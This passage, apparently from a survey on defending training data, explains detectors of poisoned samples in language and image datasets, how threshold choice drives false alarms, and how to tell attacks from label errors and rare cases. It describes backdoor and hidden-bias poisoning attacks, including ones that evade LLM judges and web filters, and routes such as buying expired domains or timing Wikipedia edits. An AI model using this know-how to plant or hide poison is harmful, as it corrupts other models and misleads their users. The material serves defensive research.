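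The main tests ran four attacks on the language model Llama-2-7B, using four question-answering datasets and a poisoning rate of 10%. The attacks used the same kinds of trigger as the tests of ProtegoFed, from rare tokens to a biblical writing style. The table shows the range of recall across the attacks, then the range of F1 scores.

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% / 49–53% | 89–90% / 94–95% | 100% / 70–73% |
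| FreebaseQA | 100% / 37–40% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.8–99.9% |
| CoQA | 98–100% / 31–50% | 99–100% / 99.5–100% | 100% / 99.6–99.7% |
| NQ | 100% / 35–71% | 98–99.6% / 99.2–99.8% | 100% / 97–98% |

GradSentry found every poisoned sample in all 16 tests, and no attack worked after filtering. On WebQA, however, 42–46% of the samples it removed were clean (calculated from its recall of 100% and F1 score of 70–73%), because the scores of clean and poisoned samples overlapped. GraCeFul had the higher F1 score in 15 of the 16 tests and cut the attack success rate to zero, also in 15. At a poisoning rate of 10%, GradSentry's perfect recall therefore gave almost no more protection than GraCeFul.

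GradSentry's advantage over the clustering methods CUBE and GraCeFul appears when poison is very rare or very common. Its recall stayed at 100% at every poisoning rate tested, from 1% to 90%. At rates of 5% or less, its F1 score averaged 82%, well above theirs. At rates above 50%, it averaged 99%, while CUBE and GraCeFul fell to 50% or less. GradSentry also worked on datasets too small for the other two methods to run on. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, less than either of them.

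Using gradients from the output layer again mattered, because with gradients from many of the early and middle layers, the automatic threshold flagged nearly every sample, clean or poisoned. The method worked about as well with full fine-tuning as with training only a small set of added parameters. Poisoned samples also scored higher than clean ones in six other language models, although the best threshold varied by model.

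In all of these experiments, whatever the trigger, the attacker added the same invitation to click a malicious link to the end of a correct answer. Even the attack designed to evade GradSentry used it. A program that searched for long phrases repeated across many replies would have found this poison without computing any gradients. The tests of GraCeFul used the same invitation and the same four datasets, and the two research teams overlap, so those tests are not independent evidence. It is still unknown how either method would score a harmful reply that reads like all the others.

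### Language models as judges

A language model can also act as a judge, reading each sample and deciding whether it belongs in the training set. The judge can recognise a harmful request in any wording and doesn't need access to the weights of the model being trained. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested judges and several other filters against an attack that uses ordinary-looking, concise answers to give a model a hidden bias in favour of a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom.

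The researchers tried two main filters, each in a basic and an informed version. The word-frequency filter looked for words that were more common in the suspect data than in a reference dataset. Its basic version used a public dataset as the reference, and its informed version used a clean copy of the poisoned data. The second filter was a judge. Its basic version read 1,000 samples, listed suspicious themes and removed every sample that matched one. Its informed version instead received a full description of the attack, including the chosen subject and some examples.

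Draganov and colleagues checked that these filters could stop other attacks:

- **A backdoor with a made-up trigger word.** Both basic filters caught all of the poisoned samples. The judge also flagged 6% of the clean ones.
- **Facts about Hitler that lead a model to adopt his persona.** Both informed filters caught everything.
- **A dataset about Israeli dishes, also designed to change a model's wider behaviour.** The informed judge caught everything, and the informed word filter caught nothing.
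- **Two attacks that hide a code in answers to harmless multiple-choice questions.** A judge that knew the code removed all of the coded answers and kept all of the ordinary ones.

Against Phantom Transfer, the same filters found almost nothing. The table shows the share of poisoned samples that each one flagged, across four subjects.

| Filter | Basic version | Informed version |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 4.1–5.1% | 4.3–5.4% |
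| Language-model judge | 0.1–1.2% | 1.4–5.8% |

The basic word filter flagged 3.6% of samples in comparable clean data and the basic judge flagged 7.8%, so neither found poison better than random selection would.

Filtering also did little to reduce the attack's effect on the trained models. Draganov and colleagues asked each model 50 questions about its favourites and counted how often it named the attacker's subject. GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80% of the time after they deleted a random tenth of the data, and 64% of the time after the informed judge filtered the data. For the United Kingdom, the figures were 50% and 56%. Having another model paraphrase every answer weakened the attack in most cases but did not stop it.

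Four detectors that use representations (activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and an isolation forest) also failed to stop the attack. After one of these was used to filter the training data, GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's subject 30–82% of the time, compared with 36–78% after random deletion.

This test was hard for those four because the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned samples, with no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The representations also came from a general-purpose sentence model, whereas spectral signatures and activation clustering were designed for a model trained on the poison. Neither point explains the poor results of the informed filters, which had a clean reference dataset or a description of the attack. Draganov and colleagues did not test GradSentry or any other gradient-based detector.

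The samples contain some detectable signal. A classifier trained on labelled examples of this poison sorted samples into five groups, one clean and one for each subject, with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped one of the four attacks completely. A real defender would not have such examples, because they would not know the attacker's subject in advance.

The attack's strength depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This differs from the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with a fixed number of documents. With this attack, someone who can add only a few samples to a large dataset is therefore a smaller threat than a supplier who provides most of it.

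Smaller amounts of poison can also escape text filters. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026), 100 poisoned samples among 5,140 made a model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. In detecting the poisoned samples, the best of ten filter settings had an F1 score of 0.378, and a language-model judge scored 0.024.

### Screening at pretraining scale

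Developers already filter out most of the web text they collect, and these filters might remove poison by accident. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented corpus used to train the OLMo language models. The researchers assumed that an attacker would post the poison in public comment sections. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced comments in stored copies of web pages with planted text and ran the pages through the filters.

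They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages. In 72% of cases, the planted text survived the step that extracts plain text from a page. The extracted pages then went through three filters:

| Filter | What it checks | Share of pages that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Blocked addresses, length, symbols, repetition | 28.8% |
| Language | Whether the text is English | 40.4% |
| Quality | A small classifier's score, with a threshold for each topic | 47.1% |

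Each percentage is a share of the pages that reached that filter, so 5.5% passed all three. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. Multiplying the rates for all the stages gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt to plant text on a randomly chosen page gets that text into the training data.

The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted text and 92.8% of the pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues found was not significant. The filters discard most pages of this kind whatever the comments contain, so the high removal rate does not show that they detect poison. If each page an attacker tries has a 0.13% chance of adding a poisoned document to the corpus, adding 250 would take about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

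Poisoned text that passes the filters may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. The models became more likely to prefer that company, even when the planted text made up a tiny share of the training tokens. After later training on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

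Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the more artificial kinds of poison, such as text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Those claims work through their meaning, which a rewriting model is supposed to preserve.

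The accidental protection that quality filtering gives against poisoned data may shrink. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that quality filtering helps less as developers use more computing power for training, and that unfiltered web text eventually gives better results than text passed through the filters it tested. Reaching that point can take an enormous amount of computation, up to about 10³⁰ operations by the paper's projection, so most developers still have good reason to filter.

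Other pretraining filters target dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes one that removes text related to biological threats. The filter first selects documents that contain at least two keywords from a list, and a small language model then examines only those documents. This second stage used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model itself, so the method is practical for an entire corpus. The keyword list keeps the computation low, but a defender can't write one without knowing the attacker's trigger or subject.

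Classifiers also have trouble with text that has both harmless and harmful uses, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The paper still describes filtering before training as safer than relying on safeguards added afterwards. It also describes a related direction, filtering out text that might give a model bad tendencies.

Gradient-based detectors don't need a list of keywords, but they take much more computation than keyword filters. GradSentry runs each sample forwards and backwards through a language model, as training does, so scoring a whole corpus with a model as large as the one being trained would take roughly as much computation as the training run. A smaller model would need less, but its gradients might not reveal the same samples. *GradSentry* covers only fine-tuning and leaves pretraining to future work. The score may also be less informative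 in pretraining, because the gradient of a long web page sums the gradients of hundreds or thousands of varied tokens and could be spread over many directions even if the page contains no poison.

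## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

An anomaly score only ranks samples, so the defender also needs a threshold for flagging them. When some clean samples score as high as poisoned ones, no threshold can separate the two groups exactly. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* notes this problem for training loss. The defender then has to miss some poisoned samples, lose some clean ones, or both.

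### Removing a fixed share

The simplest rule removes the highest-scoring share r of the dataset. Tran and colleagues used this rule, with r based on the largest amount of poison they expected. If the true poisoning rate is ε, recall cannot exceed r/ε and precision cannot exceed ε/r, however good the score is. With r = 5%, the rule removes 5% of the samples from a dataset without poison and leaves at least three-quarters of the poison in a dataset that is 20% poisoned.

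*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image-caption pairs, 20% of them poisoned. The attack succeeded 99% of the time without a filter and 98% after a filter removed a fixed 5% of the pairs. The paper's own method ranks samples by several measures and decides how many to remove based on how well the rankings agree. It removed 20% of the data, including all the poison, and the attack success rate fell to 4%.

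TraceGuard's choice can also go wrong. On the same attack, at four poisoning rates below 5%, it removed 10% of the data each time but caught none of the poison. On another attack, its recall fell from 100% when 10% of the data was poisoned to 3% when 20% was.

Knowing the exact poisoning rate doesn't help if the ranking is poor. In an attack that poisoned half the data, removing the top half of one ranking caught 51% of the poison, about as much as a random selection would.

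### Multiples of the median absolute deviation

A second rule flags a sample with score s if

(s − m) / (1.48 × MAD) > c

Here m is the median score, MAD is the median absolute deviation (the median distance from m), and c is often 3. SCR, the detector that compares samples with verified clean ones, screens classes with a version of this rule that omits the factor of 1.48 and sets the limit at 10.

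If the clean scores are bell-shaped and there is no poison, c = 3 flags about 0.13% of samples, or 1,350 in a million. Many scores have a longer tail, such as the spectral score, which is a squared distance. If the distances before squaring are bell-shaped, the same rule flags about 13% of clean samples.

Large amounts of poison raise the threshold. When 40% of the samples are poisoned and all of them score high, the threshold moves from 3 to about 9.6 standard deviations above the clean average, so poisoned samples that score 8 standard deviations above it go undetected. Once more than 50% of the samples are poisoned, the median falls among the poisoned samples.

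### The valley between two peaks

If clean samples mostly score low and poisoned ones high, a plot of the scores has two peaks, and the lowest point between them is a natural threshold. *GradSentry* finds it by drawing a smooth curve through the scores s₁ to s_N:

ĝ(x) = (1 / Nh) Σᵢ K((x − sᵢ) / h), where h = 1.06 σ̂ N^(−1/5)

The function K is a bell curve, so the formula adds up small bell curves, one over each score. Their width h depends on the number of samples N and the scores' standard deviation σ̂. The threshold is the point where ĝ is lowest between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1.

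This rule doesn't require knowing the poisoning rate, and it can work even when most of the data is poisoned. But without poison, or with too little to form a peak, there may be no valley. In that case, GradSentry uses a fixed threshold of 0.7. The best threshold was around 0.70 for the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral but often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia, where 0.7 could flag many clean samples.

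The valley can also be in the wrong place. With gradients from one middle layer of Llama-2-7B, the automatic threshold flagged nearly every sample and gave an F1 score of 18%, while the best possible threshold would have given 95%.

### Limits calibrated on clean references

A defender with verified clean samples can set the threshold from those samples' scores. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a detector for requests to a language model. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores of about 100 trigger-free requests, and its false positive rate on other trigger-free requests was 5–8%.

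SCR has only 30 references per class, too few to estimate a high percentile directly. Yang and colleagues instead assume that clean scores are bell-shaped and set the threshold at

τ = s̄ + t × σ̂ × √(1 + 1/m)

where s̄ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the m reference scores. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in estimates from small samples. They chose t so that a new clean sample should exceed τ 1% of the time. With 30 references, τ is 2.50 standard deviations above the mean. With five references it is 4.10, so more poison can pass underneath.

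In practice, SCR flagged far more than 1% of the clean samples in the classes it examined. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged an average of 1.96% of all clean images. If the flagged images all came from the attacked class, SCR flagged about a fifth of that class. One likely reason is that SCR fits its scoring direction to the suspect samples rather than the references.

A calibrated limit does not change when the suspect data contain a lot of poison, as long as the references are clean and the score does not depend on the suspect data. On a dataset without poison, a limit set for a 1% false alarm rate still flags 10,000 samples in a million. SCR avoids this by screening the classes first.

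Calibration also fails if the references differ from the clean data under inspection. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that checks whole models. Its threshold was based on clean models trained with the same settings, and it wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes before scoring removed both false alarms.

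### Limiting the share of false alarms

A defender can also limit the share of flagged samples that are clean. *Beyond Validity* (2026) describes how to do this with p-values. A sample's p-value is (1 + the number of references that score at least as high) / (m + 1), so a small value means few clean samples look as unusual. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all n samples from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most kq/n, and flags the first k samples. Under certain conditions, the share of clean samples among those flagged is at most q on average. If there is no poison, the chance of flagging anything is at most q.

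Detecting rare poison this way takes many reference samples. Suppose a defender wants to flag 1,000 poisoned samples in a million and accepts that 10% of all flagged samples will be false alarms, which allows 111 clean samples. The flagged samples then need p-values below about 0.00011. With m reference samples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so the defender needs about 9,000 verified samples. The 10% limit holds only on average, so the share of false alarms in a particular dataset can be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops bounds on the share in the dataset at hand.

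### Why most alarms about rare poison are false

With poisoning rate ε, recall R and false positive rate F, precision is

P = εR / (εR + (1 − ε)F)

When ε is small, even a low false positive rate produces more false alarms than true ones. The table applies the formula to three cases. The last uses SCR's average recall and false positive rate on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Recall | False positive rate | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Precision |
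|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 poisoned in 1,000,000 | 99.5% | 2% | 995 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| 250 poisoned in 1,000,000 | 99.5% | 2% | 249 | 19,995 | 1.2% |
| 500 poisoned in 50,000 | 99.7% | 1.96% | 499 | 970 | 34% |

For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.1% with 1,000 poisoned samples, and to 0.025% with 250.

The poisoning rate can matter more than the quality of the detector. SCR had a false positive rate of 1.0% and a precision of about 49% on a sticker attack that poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. On another attack that poisoned 5%, its false positive rate rose to 2.1%, but its precision was also higher, at about 71%.

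Many papers report recall and the F1 score but not precision. Since F1 = 2PR / (P + R), a reader can recover it:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

With a tenth of WebQA's 3,401 training questions poisoned by the rare-token attack, GradSentry had a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 71.5%, which implies a precision of 56%. It flagged all 340 poisoned samples and about 270 clean ones, a false positive rate of 9%. If only 1% of the samples were poisoned, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 10%.

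### Datasets with no poison

Most datasets a defender checks may contain no poison, in which case every flag is a false alarm. *GradSentry* tested three detectors of poisoned text on such datasets. The table shows the share of clean samples each detector kept.

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 79% | 52% | 89% |
| FreebaseQA | 66% | 96% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 57% | 78% | 99.9% |
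| NQ | 91% | 92% | 99.4% |
| Average | 73% | 79% | 97% |

GraCeFul always discards the smaller of two clusters, and on WebQA that cluster was nearly half the dataset. SCR's class screen prevented all false alarms on three clean image datasets.

TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the samples from clean datasets with a single source, and 20% from a mixture of sources. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the samples from one source and 6% of those from another. A filter like this can therefore change what a dataset covers as well as its size.

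The number of flagged samples is also weak evidence of an attack. A detector with a false positive rate of 2% flags 20,000 samples in a clean dataset of a million, and about 20,975 if 1,000 are poisoned. A rise in the false positive rate from 2.0% to 2.1% would increase the number by about as much without any poisoning.

### How much poison can stay

A detector needs almost complete recall if a few missed samples are enough for the attack to work. For the backdoors Souly and colleagues tested, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the data, so adding clean data would not make the missed samples safe.

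Fine-tuning can require very few poisoned samples to plant a backdoor. In one setup in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned samples made a backdoor reliable in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer were enough in one with 7 billion. If 23 samples are enough, a filter needs a recall above 95% when the attacker plants 500 and above 99.5% when the attacker plants 5,000. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) found that a few dozen poisoned recordings could make attacks on a speech-command classifier much more successful. Removing 99% of the poison in that test still left 54 recordings.

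High recall also did not stop one of the attacks on image-caption pairs. TraceGuard found 91% of the poisoned samples, but when Li and colleagues removed only those samples, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 81% without a filter. Removing all the poisoned samples cut the success rate to 2%.

Other attacks fail even when some poison remains, as in some tests of spectral signatures. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell in advance how much poison is safe to leave.

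### What over-removal costs

A filter lowers the poisoned share of a dataset only if its recall is higher than its false positive rate. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes poison that code owners add to their code to stop others from training on it. When half the samples were poisoned, the paper found that activation clustering removed 15% of the poison and 65% of the clean code, leaving a dataset that was 71% poison.

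The effect of filtering on accuracy varies. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) removed 10% of a large set of image-caption pairs with little effect on the model's normal performance. In tests by Han and colleagues, FLARE's filtering roughly halved accuracy.

Attack success rates alone don't show how much data a defence removes or how much accuracy the model loses. Against one clean-label attack, SAGE and EPIC both reduced the success rate from 95% to 5%, but SAGE removed 897 images and EPIC removed 20,174. Accuracy was 95% without a defence, 90% with SAGE and 88% with EPIC, so the number of images removed did not predict the loss of accuracy well.

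Accuracy can fall after filtering even when no clean data is lost. On one attack, TraceGuard's filtering reduced accuracy from 90% to 72%. When Li and colleagues deleted only the poisoned samples, accuracy was still only 70%.

### Choosing a threshold from the two costs

If each missed poisoned sample costs a and each lost clean sample costs b, the total cost at threshold t is

a × (number poisoned) × (1 − R(t)) + b × (number clean) × F(t)

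Suppose a million samples include 1,000 poisoned ones. A strict threshold with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% misses 100 poisoned samples and removes 999 clean ones. A looser threshold with a recall of 99.5% and a false positive rate of 2% misses 5 and removes 19,980. The looser threshold catches 95 more poisoned samples but also removes 18,981 more clean ones, so it is worth using if missing one poisoned sample does more harm than losing about 200 clean ones.

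This calculation treats every missed sample as equally harmful, but many attacks need a minimum number of samples to work. If an attack needs 250, both thresholds stop it, and the stricter one saves almost 19,000 clean samples. If it needs 50, only the looser threshold stops it. A defender should therefore estimate how many poisoned samples an attack needs, then choose the strictest threshold expected to leave fewer than that.

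The defender can estimate F from clean reference data, but R and the amount of poison depend on the attack, which is unknown. Assuming a large attack and tolerating little leftover poison is safer, but it requires a looser threshold, which produces more false alarms. If people review flagged samples before deletion, each false alarm takes up reviewers' time instead of removing clean data. At one minute per sample, reviewing the 19,980 clean samples flagged in this example would take 333 hours.

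## Deciding whether a flagged sample is an attack, an error or a rare case

When poisoned samples are rare, most alarms are false, so a defender has to work out whether each flagged sample is an attack, an error or a rare case before deciding what to do with it. The defender can't tell from the anomaly score, and may not be able to tell even from a close study of the whole dataset without assuming something about the attack.

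### Why a backdoor can look like a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a planted trigger can be indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these data were then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The altered photographs were fairly realistic, and their labels were correct. An attacker may not need to alter the dataset at all. In ordinary ImageNet, tennis balls already work as a trigger for the class "tennis ball", and in CIFAR-10, adding antlers to a picture makes models more likely to answer "deer".

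A hat planted as a trigger and a tennis ball that occurs naturally in photographs can both predict a class. Robust statistics can separate planted points from genuine ones because it assumes that genuine data have a known structure, such as a bell-shaped distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor detector must rely on some assumption about the data or the attack, and that it fails when the assumption is false. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean samples are separable in a learned representation. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, which isn't true of a hat, or that training on poisoned samples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones, which isn't true of some clean-label attacks.

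The argument covers only what is inside the dataset. It doesn't rule out evidence from elsewhere, such as a record of who uploaded a picture.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues chose an assumption tied to the attack's success. Let g(k) be the average score that models give to the labels of samples with a certain feature, when exactly k other samples in the training set have that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such sample:

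s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A clean model ignores the trigger, so g is low when there are no poisoned samples. If the attack works, g is high once all the poisoned samples are present, so s must be large somewhere in between. The assumption is that no other feature shared by the same number of samples is as strong. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's trigger first.

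Their detector looks for the samples that share the strongest feature:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the dataset, and record their output on every sample.
2. For each sample, fit a linear formula that predicts this output from the list of samples in the training half. The weights estimate how much each training sample helps.
3. Search for groups whose members help one another much more than outside samples do. An exact search would take too long, so start from 1,000 random groups of each size and swap samples in and out while the result improves.
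4. Score each sample by how often it ends up in one of these groups, and remove the highest-scoring 10%.

In eight attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on images with the trigger was 11–76% without a defence. After filtering and retraining, it rose to 83–85%, within one percentage point of the accuracy on clean images. However, in three of the attacks the filter removed 5,000 images when only 750 were poisoned, so at least 85% of the removed images were clean. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points across the eight attacks. The method also took 100,000 training runs per attack, which rules it out for large models.

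The assumption failed in one test with 2,500 poisoned images. A random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 of them, which was enough for the model to learn the backdoor fully. Adding another poisoned image made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero and barely distinguished poisoned samples from clean ones (an AUROC of 0.61). Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUROC to 0.99, but a defender who doesn't know how many images are poisoned wouldn't know which subset size to use.

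Natural features can also be strong. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where one more photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A detector that always removes the top 10% of samples could therefore delete such breeds from a clean dataset.

### Why models need rare samples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explained why losing those samples matters. He treated each class as a mixture of distinct groups, such as bird species photographed from different angles. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Some groups will then have only one sample in the training set, and often the model can only get that sample right by memorising its label. Feldman measures memorisation as

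Pr(correct label | trained with the sample) − Pr(correct label | trained without it)

Whether memorising helps depends on how common the group is. If the training set has n samples and the group makes up about 1/n of all data, the trained model will probably have to classify other members of the group, and the memorised label will help. If the group is far rarer, the label is useless. It's impossible to tell from a single sample which case applies, so a model that memorises the useful samples has to memorise useless ones too.

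Feldman proved that

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of one-off samples the model gets wrong)

where τ is the expected frequency of a group that appears exactly once in the training set. In his example, 50,000 samples come from 50,000 possible groups, and the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are the only one from their group, and a model that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the minimum. Deleting them should do similar damage, since the model then has nothing to learn their labels from.

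The analysis also indicates that a defender can hope to find a labelling error when the dataset contains many similar samples, because their labels reveal the correct one, but that nothing contradicts the wrong label when there are no similar samples. A survey of memorisation, *SoK* (2023), accordingly describes mislabelled samples and useful rare ones as statistically indistinguishable during training. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising samples can make a model worse when many labels are wrong.

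### What filtering costs small groups

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured the effect of deleting such samples. They trained 4,000 models on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100 and compared the models trained with a given image to those trained without it. They found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. Of the 888 test images in these pairs, 774 depended on just one training image.

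They then deleted the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the dataset. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% overall, and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888 test images. Part of this drop is an artefact of the dataset, because the pairs with the strongest effects were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of these were separate photographs of similar things. On ImageNet, deleting the 32% of images that models memorised most lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random 32%.

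These small groups are sets of similar pictures, and the evidence about groups of people is less direct. Feldman and Zhang expect anything that limits memorisation to harm under-represented groups most. They point to differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any one sample during training. Feldman cites experiments in which differential privacy reduced accuracy more for less well represented groups than for others. A filter that deletes unusual samples also limits what the model can memorise, so it could well have the same effect.

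Overall accuracy can hide this damage. If a group makes up 1% of the test set and its accuracy falls by 27 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.27 points. To find out how a filter affects small groups, a defender has to measure each group's accuracy before and after filtering.

### Evidence that can separate the three

A backdoor needs many samples that teach the model the same thing, so a pattern shared by many flagged samples is better evidence of an attack than a few very high scores. This is why SCR scores the direction of a residual instead of its size. Yang and colleagues explain that a large residual may only mean that the clean references don't cover some ordinary variation. Shared patterns can also have innocent causes, such as a scratched lens that marks every photograph or an annotator who misreads the instructions and makes the same mistake hundreds of times.

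A concentration of flagged samples in one class is also suspicious, because many backdoors have a single target class. But all-to-all attacks spread poisoned samples across every class, and honest labeling errors cluster in classes that people tend to confuse.

Records of where a sample came from are especially useful because they don't depend on its content. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, describes an attack that such records could expose. Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its pictures. Buying enough domains for an effective attack can cost as little as $60. If the list includes a hash of each picture (a short code computed from the file), a mismatch proves that the file has changed, but it doesn't show why.

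The other attack targets sites such as Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit pages just before a copy is made, leaving volunteers no time to undo the changes. According to an analysis that the NSA cites, this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. A burst of edits shortly before a copy is a warning sign.

NSA also suggests that a slow decline in a model's performance probably reflects changes in the world, while an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. The speed of the change is weak evidence, because an attacker can add poison slowly, and one of the innocent causes listed in the same guidance, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would be abrupt.

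### Learning and forgetting curves

Models tend to learn mislabelled, rare and difficult samples late, so slow learning alone doesn't tell them apart. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, also measured how quickly a model forgets them:

1. Split the dataset into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a model on A until it gives every sample its label, and record when it learns each one for good.
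3. Continue training on B alone. For each sample in A, record the epoch after which the model never gives it its label again.

| Kind of sample | Learned | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | Often late | Quickly |
| Rare | Late | Slowly |
| Complex (from a group that is harder to learn) | Late | Not at all |

Suppose half A contains a cat labelled "dog". Training on half B, which contains many correctly labelled cats, soon changes the model's answer to "cat". A rare sample resembles few samples in B, so little there contradicts its label and the model forgets it only gradually. A complex sample resembles samples in B that have the same label, so training on B keeps reinforcing that label. Maini and colleagues proved versions of these results for simple linear models.

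With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, forgetting time picked out the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.74 for learning time. A score based on the model's confidence throughout the first round of training did slightly better, at 0.95. Forgetting time is more useful than learning time for deciding what to delete. Deleting the images that the model learned last reduced accuracy more than deleting random ones, which suggests that many of them were valuable rare cases. Deleting the images it forgot fastest improved accuracy when some labels were wrong, and did less harm than random deletion when no labels had been changed.

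A defender needs both curves, because forgetting time alone was almost unrelated to how rare a sample was. The learning rate in the second round also matters, because the model forgets nothing if the rate is too low and can forget everything if it is too high.

The main experiments by Maini and colleagues included no poisoned samples. If both halves of a dataset contain the trigger, training on half B would reinforce the backdoor, and the poisoned samples, which models often learn early, would look like typical clean ones. If B contains no triggers, little in it contradicts the poisoned samples, so they might look like rare ones. The curves can therefore help identify labelling errors, but they can't rule out poisoning.

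### A review procedure

A reviewer can combine these kinds of evidence as follows, with the cheap checks first:

1. Group the flagged samples by representation, label and source, so that reviewers judge a few dozen groups instead of thousands of samples.
2. Inspect a random selection from each group. If a tenth of a large group differs in kind from the rest, 30 samples have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Split any group that turns out to be mixed.
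3. Check who supplied each sample, who labelled it, when it arrived and whether its hash still matches. Compare the answers with those for unflagged samples, since a contributor who supplied half the dataset will probably account for about half of any harmless group.
4. Search for a pattern that the group shares and ordinary samples of the class lack. Add it to verified samples from other classes and see whether the model's answers move towards the group's label.
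5. Retrain without the group. Compare the two models on ordinary inputs, on inputs with the suspected pattern and on verified inputs that resemble the group. Repeat this with several random seeds, and also after deleting an equal number of random samples, to see how much the results vary anyway.

Human inspection can't replace the last two steps, because reviewers miss most poisoned samples that have correct labels. Retraining a large model takes so much compute that its developer may have to retrain a smaller one instead, and the smaller model might not learn the same backdoor.

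### Three invented groups

In a hypothetical example, a detector flags 600 of 100,000 photographs of road signs, and the flagged photographs fall into three groups.

| Check | Stop signs labelled "speed limit" | Yield signs labelled "warning" | Signs half covered in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 220 | 300 | 80 |
| Inspection | Wrong labels, a small yellow square on every sign | Wrong labels, no common mark | Correct labels |
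| Source | Two new accounts, one night | 45 contributors, one annotator | One road crew, one week in January |
| Effect of adding the pattern to 500 clean signs | 470 become "speed limit" | No pattern to add | Some errors, spread over many classes |
| Effect of retraining without the group | The square now changes 4 answers in 500 | Accuracy on yield signs rises from 90% to 95% | Accuracy on snowy signs falls from 84% to 58% |
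| Decision | Remove | Relabel | Keep |

The stop signs are an attack, so the defender should remove them. The detector has probably missed others, so the defender should also search the unflagged photographs for yellow squares and examine everything else from the two accounts. A method such as SAGE could use the confirmed samples as references in that search.

The labels on the yield signs look like one annotator's misunderstanding, although an attacker can also create a backdoor by changing labels alone. The defender can correct the labels without first determining the annotator's motive, because the correction undoes the damage either way. Checking the annotator's other work would still be sensible.

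The last two checks show that snow does not make the model favour one answer and that the model needs the photographs of snowy signs, so the best response may be to collect more of them. A reviewer who relied on provenance alone might delete them, because they share a source, a date and a visible pattern.

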